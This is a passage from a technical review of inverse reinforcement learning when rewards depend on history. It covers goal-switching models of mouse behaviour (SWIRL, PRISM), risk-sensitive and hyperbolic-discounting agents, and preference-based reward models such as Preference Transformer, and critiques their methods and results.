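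For the patrol task, the search started with all sequences of length 6, which left 1,152 candidates. It then checked at most 250 pairs at each greater length. In 29 of 30 trials, it found the true machine and rooms by length 13. Choosing pairs at random still left an average of 378 candidates.

| | All sequences | Chosen sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length | 9 | 13 |
| State sequences | 382,000 | 10,300 |
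| Pairs with different behaviour | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Average running time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

Running time fell less than memory use because solving the SAT problem for the initial sequences took most of the time. In the warehouse task, the search succeeded by length 12 in all 15 trials, while random choice had made no useful progress by length 20.

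In each query, the observer asks how the demonstrator would act after a particular history. This is less demanding than the question Memarian's teacher answers, because the demonstrator only has to act, not judge whether a sequence completes the task. But Shehab and colleagues assume the answer is an exact set of action probabilities. With a simulated robot, the observer can replay the history as often as necessary. With a person or a mouse, the observer would have to arrange the same history many times to estimate the probabilities, and the demonstrator might remember the earlier attempts.

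## How are goals that change over time inferred?

A mouse in a maze may look for water first and go home later. A reward machine represents this as one task with two stages. Alternatively, the mouse may have several goals, each with its own Markovian reward. The reward at step t is r_z(sₜ, aₜ), where the hidden variable z is the goal active at that step. The observer has to infer both the rewards and when the mouse switched between them.

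### What makes the goal change

The goal may change with elapsed time. If every mouse becomes less thirsty at the same rate after entering the maze, including the time since entry in the state makes the reward Markovian.

The goal may also change at random. Suppose a mouse has a 10% chance of losing interest in water at each step, wherever it is. Its earlier moves help an observer guess its current goal, but they didn't cause it.

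A goal may also change because of what has happened, such as when a mouse stops looking for water after drinking. The reward fully depends on history only in this case, because two mice at the same place and time can have different rewards depending on where they have been.

An experimenter could turn off the water to test whether drinking causes the mice to switch goals. Mice whose goals change with time or at random would still go home at the usual times, while mice that switch because they have drunk would keep searching.

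### Drifting goals and random switches

The starting point for this work is dynamic IRL, which Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) introduced in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*. The reward at step t is a weighted sum of a few "goal maps", each of which gives every location a value:

rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖ(t) uₖ(s)

The weights αₖ(t) on the goal maps follow a random walk, so they drift gradually. For a 20-step trajectory in the 127-location mouse maze, two goal maps and their weights take 294 numbers, compared with 2,540 for a separate reward at every location and step. For thirsty mice, the method found a water map and a home map, and home became more rewarding than the water spout after about six seconds. The method predicted held-out trajectories much better than methods with a fixed reward.

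All trajectories share the same weights, which depend only on the time since the start, so the weights couldn't describe both a mouse that finds water in five seconds and another that takes a minute. Ashwood and her co-authors therefore used a clustering algorithm to select 200 similar trajectories.

In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) replaced the drift with random switches between goals. In their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), the chance of a switch depends only on the current goal. HIQL predicted the mice's behavior better than dynamic IRL did, and Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that goals change abruptly. Some of the advantage may come from something other than abrupt goal changes, because HIQL also did better in a simulation where both methods had only one goal.

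### SWIRL

Neither method lets events change the goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SWIRL, a method that does. It adds history in two places.

The first is the switching rule, P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, sₜ), which gives the probability of the next goal based on the current goal and location. A mouse can therefore be more likely to lose interest in water at the spout than elsewhere. The rule uses only the current step, but its effects can last, so a mouse may still be heading home because it drank ten steps ago.

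The second is the reward for each goal, which can depend on the last L locations. With L = 2, a mouse can earn a reward for arriving at the spout but not for staying there. Longer windows soon require a lot of computation, since 127 locations give 16,129 pairs and about 260 million sequences of four, although the corridors rule out most of them.

If the observer knew the goal at every step, fitting the rewards would be an ordinary IRL problem, and if the observer knew the rewards, the goals would be easier to guess. SWIRL uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between the two:

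1. Compute the soft-optimal policy for each goal under the current guess at its reward.
2. Compute the probability of each goal at each step, given the whole trajectory (the E-step).
3. Adjust the rewards and the switching rule to make the trajectories more likely, counting each action towards each goal in proportion to that goal's probability (the M-step).

Suppose a mouse reaches a junction and is equally likely to be seeking water or going home. Mice seeking water turn left there 90% of the time, and mice going home turn left 20% of the time. If the mouse turns left, the probability that it wants water rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. The turn counts as 0.82 of an observation for the water reward and 0.18 for the home reward. SWIRL also uses later evidence, by running one pass forwards through the trajectory and another backwards. If the mouse soon reaches the water spout, the probability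 that it wanted water at the junction rises above 82%.

EM can stop at a local peak of the likelihood, so different starting guesses can lead to different goals. Ke and colleagues ran each model ten times and compared versions with and without each kind of history on held-out data:

| Data | Switching that depends on location or behaviour | Reward that depends on the previous state |
|---|---|---|
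| Simulated grid | Better predictions | Better predictions |
| Thirsty mice in the maze | Better predictions | Better predictions |
| Mice in an empty arena | Better predictions | Worse predictions |

In the simulation, the agent earned a reward for arriving at the water or leaving it, but not for staying. Only the version with both kinds of history recovered the rewards accurately.

The maze data came from ten mice over seven hours, divided into 238 trajectories of 500 steps. The spout gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had a reason to leave. SWIRL inferred three goals, which Ke and colleagues call water, home and explore. Under the explore goal, the inferred reward for a mouse already at the spout was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1. Windows of three and four locations improved the predictions further.

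In the arena, the state was the mouse's current behaviour, such as grooming or sniffing, and the action was its next behaviour. Ke and colleagues suggest that these data contain only Markovian dependence within each goal. They also note that they merged repeated behaviours, so the time between steps varied. A model with L = 2 can reproduce any model with L = 1, so its lower score probably means the extra parameters fitted noise. A weak effect of history could still exist.

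The arena results provide little evidence about whether several goals are better than one. The single-reward baseline scored −2.206, slightly worse than guessing at random among the nine behaviours (−ln 9, or about −2.197). A reward on states and actions can reproduce any stationary policy, so a well-fitted baseline should have done better.

### PRISM

SWIRL requires the user to choose the window L. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) removes this choice. Its method, PRISM, uses a recurrent neural network, which processes the trajectory one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it. At each step the network outputs a weight fₖ for each of K goals. Only the switching between goals depends on earlier steps, and each goal's reward is Markovian.

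The E-step combines the network's weights with how well each goal explains the action:

P(zₜ = k | data) = fₖ(t) πₖ(aₜ | sₜ) / Σⱼ fⱼ(t) πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ)

Sheng and colleagues prove that the objective in each round of EM splits exactly into separate problems, one for the network and one for each reward, because the logarithm of fₖ × πₖ is a sum with the network's parameters in one term and the reward in the other. Each reward problem has a closed-form solution if the transition probabilities are known. The E-step also needs less computation than in HIQL or SWIRL, because the network's weights depend on the observed history but not on the previous hidden goal. Each step takes about K calculations, compared with K² for a Markov chain of goals.

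The theorem is about computation, and doesn't guarantee that EM finds the best fit or that the data determine the goals. For the maze data, Sheng and colleagues also added two penalties on rapid switching, which the theorem's objective doesn't include.

The first test of PRISM used a simulated agent that becomes frustrated. The agent heads for one corner of a grid, and a hidden counter records how many barriers it has met. Its chance of giving up is 15% at the first barrier and rises by 15 percentage points at each later one, up to 90%. PRISM predicted held-out behaviour best, but HIQL came close even though its Markov chain can't count barriers. PRISM also had the smallest error in state values for the "abandon" goal (5.60, compared with 6.12 for HIQL). For the original goal, a single fixed reward did better than PRISM (2.06 against 2.40), although the paper's text describes PRISM as best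 on both goals.

On the mouse maze, PRISM found the same three kinds of goal as SWIRL. PRISM's average held-out log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL with L = 2 and −0.87 for PRISM with a single goal. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 52%, 48% and 42%, respectively, for the action the mouse took.

The comparison with SWIRL may not be fair, because PRISM's network receives as input the action that the model is meant to predict, while SWIRL predicts each action from earlier steps and the current state. Suppose an animal turns left or right according to a coin flip. No forecast can average a log-likelihood better than −0.69 per turn. But a network that already has the turn as an input can select a "left" or "right" goal to match, and if each goal's policy takes its favoured turn 99% of the time, the log-likelihood is −0.01. Unless Sheng and colleagues left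 out the current action when they scored the model, PRISM's −0.65 does not measure how well it forecasts actions.

The same problem could affect their test on videos of people remotely operating a robot arm. With four goals, PRISM divided the videos into approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. These are recognisable phases, but a network could identify grasping from the closing gripper alone. The score kept improving with more goals, from −1.81 with two to −0.82 with six, as we would also expect if the network were using the current action.

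### Rewards that can change at every step

If the reward and the policy can both change at every step, Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit a policy has a separate v for each step, and only the v at the deadline is fixed, at zero. With 16 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 640 unknown rewards but only 480 independent probabilities, so 160 numbers are undetermined. A fixed reward has only 64 unknowns to fit to the same 480 probabilities, which is why a deadline can make a fixed reward identifiable up to a constant, but not a changing one.

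*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) reduces the ambiguity by assuming either that the reward rarely changes or that it combines only a few features.

Under the first assumption, the algorithm finds a reward with the fewest possible changes. It works backwards from the deadline and extends an interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy. When no constant reward fits, it starts a new interval. Each check tests whether a set of linear equations has a solution, and the total running time is polynomial. The check is hard to pass even for a short interval. Over two steps in the example above, 96 unknowns (64 rewards and 32 values) have to satisfy 128 equations.

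When working backwards, the reward chosen for a later interval affects the values at the end of the earlier one, but potential shaping ensures that this choice never forces an extra change of reward. If a constant reward explains an interval with end values v, adding Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′) | s, a] with Φ = v′ − v gives another constant reward that explains it with end values v′. The published proof adjusts the reward only at the last step, so the reward is no longer constant over the interval. Applying the shaping term at every step repairs the proof.

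Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 25-cell grid with 50 steps and five changes of reward. Given the exact policy, it found all five. With demonstrations instead, it needed an enormous number:

| Trajectories | Average number of changes found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

With fewer trajectories, the method has to allow for larger errors in the estimated policy, so a simpler reward can fit. The method never found more changes than there were.

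The second assumption resembles the goal maps of dynamic IRL, but the weights don't have to change smoothly. If we write the rewards as a matrix with one column per step, a reward built from K features gives a matrix of rank at most K. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard convex substitute.

The method was tested on a simulated agent whose reward combined two features. Walls were then added to the grid to check whether the inferred rewards still predicted the agent's behaviour. The method's reward had a log-likelihood of −1.252, almost as good as the true reward's −1.250, compared with −1.324 for a fixed reward and −1.355 for dynamic IRL. Dynamic IRL may have scored lower partly because it assumes that an agent plans as if its current reward will last forever, whereas the simulated agent planned with advance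 knowledge of how its reward would change.

Both assumptions are about rewards that change with the time step. If mice switch goals when they drink, they switch at different times, and the average policy at each step mixes the behavior of thirsty mice with that of mice going home. This average can change gradually even if every mouse switches abruptly, so the method might need many changes of reward to explain it.

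### Several goals or one goal with memory?

A hidden goal switch and a single reward with memory can predict exactly the same behaviour. In a switching model, the probability of an action after history h is

π(a | h) = Σ_z P(z | h) π_z(a | s)

A demonstrator who switches between goals follows a history-dependent policy, so some history-dependent reward fits it perfectly. Conversely, we can describe a reward machine as goal switching by treating each node as a goal and letting events determine the switches. The demonstrator's policy at each node is stationary, so it has a Markovian reward of its own. Held-out likelihood therefore can't determine whether the demonstrator is switching goals or following a single history-dependent reward.

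One description may still need less data than another. Zhu and colleagues studied nine mice choosing between two spouts, where the spout with water sometimes changed. The state recorded the choices and outcomes of the last few trials. With a single reward, a memory of three trials predicted best, and longer memories overfitted. Adding a second and third goal to the three-trial memory improved the predictions further. This supports the switching model as a compact summary, but not necessarily as an account of what the mice wanted. The three goals are called exploitation, exploration and disengaged, and the first two could both be strategies for getting water.

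The two accounts can also predict different behavior when circumstances change. In dynamic IRL, HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM, the demonstrator plans as if its current goal will never change, whereas an agent with a single reward and memory also plans for later stages.

Suppose a thirsty mouse reaches a fork with a water spout the same distance away on each side. The left spout is four steps closer to home, each step has a reward of −0.25, and there is no discounting. A mouse that plans to drink and then go home takes the left path 73% of the time, while a mouse that plans only for water takes it 50% of the time. A switching model can fit the 73% by adding 1 to the reward for the left spout's water. But if the experimenter moves the exit so that the right spout is four steps closer to home, the mouse that plans ahead goes left 27% of the time, while the fitted switching model still predicts 73%.

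Whether behavior is described as changing goals or as one stable goal can also affect practical advice. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) applied HIQL to 2,938 people playing games in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. It classifies 21.4% as "Switchers", who often alternate between cooperative and selfish intentions, and recommends patience because brief defections often reverse. But someone with one stable preference for treating others as they have been treated could also alternate, and would start contributing again only if the others did.

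## What if the history dependence comes from attitudes to risk or delay?

An agent can have one fixed goal and a Markovian reward, and still act differently in the same state after different histories. This can happen when the agent doesn't maximise the expected sum of its rewards, discounted at a constant rate. If it is sensitive to risk, its choices may depend on how much reward it has already collected. If its discount rate isn't constant, its choices may depend on how much time has passed.

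Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total reward. It can choose a certain reward of 5 or a gamble with equal chances of 11 and 0.

| Reward so far | Expected square root if it takes the 5 | Expected square root if it gambles | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √5 = 2.24 | ½√11 + ½√0 = 1.66 | Take the 5 |
| 100 | √105 = 10.247 | ½√111 + ½√100 = 10.268 | Gamble |

The state, options and payments are the same in both rows, but the agent chooses differently. The square root rises steeply near 0, so the agent avoids the risk of ending up with nothing. Around 100 the curve is almost straight, so the agent takes the gamble for its higher average (5.5 against 5). The choice switches when the agent has collected about 10.1.

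If the agent arrives with 0 half the time and with 100 half the time, an observer who sees only the state will see it gamble half the time. Using the maximum causal entropy method, the observer will infer that the two options are worth the same, although the agent is never indifferent between them. A different Markovian reward wouldn't solve this, because Markovian rewards can generally reproduce only affine transformations of the original return.

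Adding the total reward so far to the state would make the agent's policy Markovian, as the order flag did for the coffee robot. But Lazzati and Metelli point out that the observer in IRL doesn't know the reward, so can't work out this total and would have to record every past state and action instead.

### Learning a utility from demonstrations

Lazzati and Metelli describe the demonstrator with two functions. The reward r captures the task, and a utility U captures the attitude to risk. Over an episode of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting, the demonstrator follows a policy that maximises

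E[U(r₁(s₁, a₁) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H))]

U is continuous and strictly increasing, with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H to fix its scale. The agent is risk-neutral if U is a straight line, risk-averse if its curve flattens, and risk-seeking if its curve steepens. In a deterministic environment, the agent picks the trajectory with the highest total reward whatever the shape of U, so an observer can learn about U only in environments with randomness.

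The only history the agent's best policy depends on is the total reward so far. We can find this policy by planning over pairs of a state and a total, where the agent receives U(total) at the end of the episode and no reward before then. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, so Lazzati and Metelli round each reward to a multiple of some small number. With 16 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, rounding to multiples of 0.05 leaves at most 181 totals before the last step, compared with up to 64⁹ (about 2 × 10¹⁶) without rounding.

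They assume that the observer knows r and wants to infer U, which is the reverse of the usual IRL problem. Inferring both is harder, and they leave it to future work. With only one decision, behaviour depends only on the combination U(r), so the observer can't tell whether someone who refuses a gamble for money dislikes risk or has little use for the extra money.

Even when the reward is known, demonstrations are usually consistent with many utility functions. The two choices in the table imply only that U(5) > ½U(11) and U(105) < ½U(100) + ½U(111). The square root satisfies both conditions, but so does the total raised to the power 0.6. Starting from 0, an agent with the square root utility would choose 5 for certain over an even chance of 18, while an agent with the other utility would choose the gamble.

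Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities explaining the same demonstrations can have no optimal policy in common once the rewards or transition probabilities change. Even in the original environment, a policy that is almost optimal under one utility can be far from optimal under the other.

Demonstrations in several environments narrow the set of possible utilities. No real observer has demonstrations from every environment, but one who knew the optimal policies for every possible reward and dynamics could narrow the set to a single utility. For any total x, this observer could find the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting x for certain and a gamble that gives the highest possible total with probability p and otherwise nothing. That p equals U(x) / U(highest total). For the square-root agent, 25 for certain is as good as a 50% chance of 100.

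### Two algorithms

Both of Lazzati and Metelli's algorithms measure how badly a candidate utility fits by how much the demonstrator would be losing if that were its true utility:

loss(U) = (best achievable expected U) − (expected U of the demonstrator's policy)

The loss is zero if the demonstrations are optimal under U. The first algorithm, CATY-UL, tests a proposed utility. It estimates the demonstrator's distribution of returns from the data, finds the best achievable value by planning, and accepts the utility if the loss, summed over the environments, is below a threshold.

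The second, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a utility. It starts with a guess, finds the best policy under that guess, and compares the policy's returns with the demonstrator's. With one environment, the update for each possible total y is

U(y) ← U(y) − α [η\*(y) − η_E(y)]

where η\* and η_E are the probabilities of ending with y under the best policy and the demonstrator's policy, and α is a step size. Suppose the guess is a straight line and the demonstrator, starting from 0, takes the 5. The best policy under the guess gambles, so it ends with 11 more often than the demonstrator and with 5 less often. The update lowers U(11) and raises U(5), which bends the line towards risk aversion. The algorithm then moves the result to the nearest increasing function whose slope stays below a limit L. After many rounds, it returns the average of its guesses.

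To test one utility to within ε in N environments, CATY-UL needs roughly N²H²/ε² demonstrations per environment, regardless of the number of states. Testing all utilities with slopes up to L, or running TRACTOR-UL, takes roughly N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴ per environment, so halving ε multiplies that number by 16. Both algorithms need a simulator to estimate the transition probabilities. With enough data, TRACTOR-UL returns a utility under which the demonstrator loses at most ε, but it may not be the demonstrator's own utility. When Lazzati and Metelli ran TRACTOR-UL on one person's choices, the result depended on the starting guess.

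### Fifteen people and a hypothetical game

Those choices came from a questionnaire that 15 lab members answered about a game with four levels and five steps. Players start on the second level. At each step, they can stay and collect the level's pay (€0, €30, €100 or €500), try to climb for no pay with a one-in-three chance of success, or collect double pay with a one-in-five risk of dropping a level. The questions varied the level, the step and the player's winnings so far.

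Ten of the 15 gave answers that depended on their winnings, which no Markovian policy can reproduce. This is decent evidence that the effect exists, although the money was imaginary and the questions may have drawn attention to the winnings by stating them. The other five may still have been risk-averse, because someone with a utility of 1 − exp(−G), where G is their total winnings, is risk-averse but makes the same choices regardless of what they have already won.

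Lazzati and Metelli also compared four utilities by the demonstrator's loss, as a percentage of the best achievable value:

| Utility | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Square root | 13% |
| Fitted to each person's answers about single gambles | 22% |
| Straight line (risk-neutral) | 28% |
| Square | 45% |

They conclude that the square root describes people better than the risk-neutral model. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a flatter utility makes almost any mistake seem smaller. Suppose a player gets €50 for certain when €100 for certain was available. This is a mistake under all three fixed utilities, but the loss is 29% under the square root, 50% under the straight line and 75% under the square. The paper also states that the square root beat the individually fitted utility for every participant, but its table shows this for only 12 of the 15.

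### Copying or assuming an attitude to risk

An observer who only wants to imitate a risk-sensitive demonstrator doesn't need to know the demonstrator's utility. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) tries to reproduce the demonstrator's whole distribution of returns. Matching occupancies guarantees only the right average return. Suppose the two-step demonstrator earns 1 for each A, starts with either action equally often and always switches, so its total is always 1. A copy that matches its occupancies but ignores the past takes A half the time at each step and ends with a total of 0 or 2 in half of all episodes.

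Lazzati and Metelli prove that a policy can exactly match the demonstrator's distribution of total reward if it uses the state, the step and the reward accumulated so far, whatever the demonstrator remembers. The policy takes each action as often as the demonstrator does in that state, at that step, with that accumulated reward. In small simulated environments with two states and five steps, this method's average error fell to 0.005 with 10,000 demonstrations. The error of ordinary imitation, which ignores accumulated reward, levelled off at 0.068. When the demonstrator's policy was Markovian, ordinary imitation did slightly better (0.003 against 0.004) because it has fewer numbers to estimate.

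This method also requires a known reward. Lazzati and Metelli prove that when the reward is unknown but the dynamics are known, a number of demonstrations polynomial in the size of the problem is enough to match the returns under every possible reward at once. However, they have no efficient algorithm for finding a policy that does this.

In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) infer the reward but choose the attitude to risk in advance. In their main experiments, the learner usually maximises the average of its worst 5% of returns. They model the reward for each state and action as a probability distribution and adjust it until the demonstrator is at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given return. The learner's policy uses only the current state, but Lazzati and Metelli note that the best policy for this kind of objective generally depends on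 the past.

People also give too much weight to rare bad outcomes. No utility function can represent this tendency, because it violates the independence axiom, but prospect theory, a model from psychology, can. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies prospect theory to a robot that has to move among people without hitting them. In preliminary experiments with comparisons from risk-sensitive users, a learner based on prospect theory recovered much better rewards than one based on expected utility.

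### Changing one's mind about the gym

Behavioural scientists have found that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), often describes people better than the usual exponential discounting (γᵗ). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Membership costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. Going home is worth 0 and ends the episode. With k = 1, the values are:

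| When the person decides | Value of exercising | Value of going home |
|---|---|---|
| Before buying a membership | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | 0 |
| After buying a membership | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | 0 |

The person wants to join and exercise, but after joining would rather go home. With exponential discounting, a delay of one step multiplies the value of every future plan by γ, so the ranking of the plans stays the same. No other form of discounting has this property.

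Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways of dealing with the conflict. A resolute agent sticks to its first plan, so it joins and exercises. A naive agent makes a new plan at each step and wrongly expects to follow it, so it joins and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it won't exercise, so it doesn't join.

A resolute agent may need to know how much time has passed. Suppose it can have a reward of 2 now or 3 at the next step. If this choice comes at the start, it takes the 2, because 3 a step later is worth only 1.5. If the choice comes two steps into the episode, the rewards are worth 2/3 and 3/4 as valued from the start, so it waits. Naive and sophisticated agents don't need to know the time, and in episodes of limited length they always have a stationary policy. Testing for history-dependent behaviour therefore can't reveal that these agents discount hyperbolically.

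### What a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour reveals

To study what an observer can infer, Skalse and Abate make the choices noisy, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), where Q(s, a) is the value of an action as the naive or sophisticated agent calculates it. These agents differ slightly from the soft-optimal agents of earlier sections because Q includes no entropy bonus and does not account for noise in later choices. With β = 1, the naive agent joins the gym 73% of the time and, once it has joined, exercises 27% of the time.

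The probabilities in a state depend only on differences in Q, so two rewards lead to the same behaviour exactly when

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ of the state. Skalse and Abate call this naive or sophisticated potential shaping, depending on which agent's Q it uses. With exponential discounting, it reduces to the familiar ambiguity of potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

They prove that every Φ corresponds to some reward, which we can construct by working backwards from the end of the episode. In each state, the new expected reward is Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s) minus the value that the agent expects from later steps under the new reward. (The final formula in the published proof adds this last term, but the derivation shows that it should be subtracted.) Unlike in ordinary shaping, there is no simple formula, and which rewards are equivalent depends on the transition probabilities.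 The theorems require episodes of limited length, because the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … have no finite sum, and they don't cover resolute agents.

In the gym example, the ambiguity covers two very different people:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefits of exercise | 30 | 0 |

If both are naive and discount hyperbolically, they behave identically. Person 2 enjoys signing up and gets nothing from exercise. If they discounted exponentially with γ = 0.9, Person 1 would do best to join and exercise, and Person 2 would do best to join and go home. An observer who knows exactly how they discount still can't tell which of them would exercise if they planned consistently.

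Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is nearly universal. Suppose two discount functions give different weights, d₁ and d₂, to a reward one step away. In any environment where actions affect which non-final states the agent reaches, every reward has a counterpart that leads to the same behaviour under the first discount function but not under the second. The counterpart adds x to the reward for entering a suitable state and subtracts x/d₁ from the reward for leaving it. These changes cancel under the first discount function but leave x(1 − d₂/d₁) under the second.

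### Would a standard method recover the right reward?

Suppose an observer applies maximum causal entropy IRL to the gym-goers with γ = 0.9, and we tell the observer that going home is worth 0 and the benefits are worth 30. The last two rows of the table show the results of testing the inferred rewards on a new gym where members can't skip the exercise.

| | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|
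| Joins | 73% | 27% |
| Exercises after joining | 27% | 27% |
| Inferred reward for joining (true value −1) | 0.72 | −1.28 |
| Inferred reward for exercising (true value −16) | −28 | −28 |
| Predicted to join if exercise is compulsory | 45% | 10% |
| Would join if exercise is compulsory | 73% | 73% |

The inferred rewards fit the original behaviour perfectly, but they are wrong. They make the naive agent seem to enjoy paying for a membership, and make both agents seem to hate exercise far more than they do. Under the inferred rewards, joining and going home is better than joining and exercising, whereas under the true rewards the opposite holds for anyone who discounts exponentially at 0.9.

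These errors can also arise outside the gym. Skalse and Abate show that the maximum causal entropy model is robust only to a wrong entropy weight, so there is no general guarantee for agents like these. How large the errors typically are with hyperbolic discounting remains an open question. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and others (2021) in which more accurate models of human behaviour reduced the error in the inferred reward.

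Choices about commitment could show an observer that the discounting is not exponential. The sophisticated agent joins more often when exercise is compulsory, because the rule stops it from changing its mind. An exponential discounter never gains from losing an option, so a rise in membership would count against the standard model. This test wouldn't detect the naive agent, which joins 73% of the time either way.

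Economists have also tried to infer the discounting from ordinary choices. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study sophisticated agents who discount future rewards exponentially and apply one extra discount to all of them. They assume that certain changes in circumstances affect future rewards but not current ones (exclusion restrictions). Under these assumptions, the data usually determine both discount factors, but the estimates are imprecise because the restrictions capture preference reversals poorly.

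## Do reward models trained on human comparisons need the assumption?

An observer can also learn what people want by asking them to judge behaviour. The usual method is to show someone two clips of an agent, ask which is better, and fit a reward to many such answers. Developers use it to train chatbots, and robotics researchers use it for simulated walkers and robot arms. With these comparisons, fitting a history-dependent reward is only slightly harder than fitting a Markovian one.

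### The standard model

Let σ₀ and σ₁ be two trajectory segments. The standard model, due to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, makes the probability of preferring σ₁ a logistic function of the difference in total reward:

P(σ₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(σ₀) − R(σ₁))), where R(σ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)

If people compare segments by the logistic rule, they pick a segment whose total reward is 1 higher 73% of the time. A soft-optimal agent chooses between two actions by the same rule. The Markov assumption is that the total is a sum of per-step rewards, as if the person judged each step on its own and added up the results. *PrefO2O* and *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, both from October 2026, still sum rewards this way.

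The observer fits r by maximum likelihood. When the person chooses σ₁, that comparison contributes this gradient:

[1 − P(σ₁ preferred)] × [∇R(σ₁) − ∇R(σ₀)]

With demonstrations, the observer had to subtract an average over the trajectories that a soft-optimal agent would produce, which meant solving a planning problem at every update. Comparisons don't require this planning because both segments are already in the data. Replacing the sum of rewards with a neural network that reads the whole segment leaves the formula unchanged and still requires no planning.

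Suppose an evaluator in the two-step example values switching at 1, so they prefer A, B to A, A 73% of the time. A model with one reward w for switching recovers w = 1 from that percentage. A model that assigns reward θ to each A, fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of all six possible pairs, gets θ = 0 and predicts 50% for every pair.

Comparisons can also show that the Markovian model is wrong. As with the commuter's four ways of travelling, any Markovian reward gives A, B and B, A the same combined reward as A, A and B, B. The log-odds of preferring A, B to A, A and of preferring B, A to B, B must therefore add up to 0, but for this evaluator they add up to 2. The same test works whenever two segments pass through the same state, because swapping what follows that state must leave their combined reward unchanged. A failed test could also mean that the logistic formula is wrong.

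History dependence becomes a problem again when an agent trains on the fitted reward, because the agent then has to remember whatever parts of the history the reward depends on.

### A hidden state that builds up

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, added a hidden state h that accumulates as the evaluator watches:

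R(σ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The hidden state might represent the evaluator's mood or a fact about the task that the recorded state omits. It works like the node of a reward machine, but it is a list of numbers instead of one of a few nodes, and a recurrent neural network learns both δ and r. The hidden state can't affect what happens next in the environment.

Early and colleagues designed five simulated tasks in which rewards depend on the past. In one, a treasure zone gives a reward only if the agent has already collected a key, but the state records only the agent's position. In another, the treasure gives a reward of −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 after that. Compared with a Markovian model, their best network reduced the mean squared error in predicted returns from 7.8 to 0.4 on the key task and from 131 to 0.6 on the timed one. The smallest improvement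 across the five tasks was about fourfold.

They then trained agents on the learned rewards, with the learned hidden state as an extra input. With the best network, these agents performed nearly as well as agents that had the true reward and the true hidden state, and did better on two tasks. Agents that had the true reward but no hidden state did poorly. This comparison measures how much memory helps the agent, since they didn't train an agent on the Markovian reward model.

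A program labelled whole trajectories with exact numerical scores. The experiments therefore show that a network can recover this kind of reward from clean data, but not whether people's judgements have this form.

### Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used human comparisons. Their model is

R(σ) = Σₜ wₜ(σ) r(s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ)

The reward r at each step can depend on everything earlier in the segment. The weight wₜ can depend on the whole segment, including later steps, because a few memorable moments often heavily influence how people judge an experience. If every weight is 1 and r does not depend on earlier steps, this is the standard model.

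The researchers themselves compared 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips for each data set. Kim and colleagues used the fitted model to assign rewards to a fixed collection of trajectories, then trained agents on that collection. In the table, the maze and walking scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert, and the robot-arm scores are success rates.

| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | Markovian model | Recurrent network | Preference Transformer |
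|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze) | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The large gain on AntMaze is weak evidence that people's judgements depend on history. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment, replacing the human judges with a program that chose whichever segment had the higher total under the benchmark's Markovian reward. The Preference Transformer still scored higher, by 50.0 to 26.3. They suggest that access to the past helps the network produce a reward that is easier to learn from.

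AntMaze is also unreliable. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports a bug in how AntMaze sets goals. According to *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), leading algorithms score below 12 once the bug is fixed, even with the true reward.

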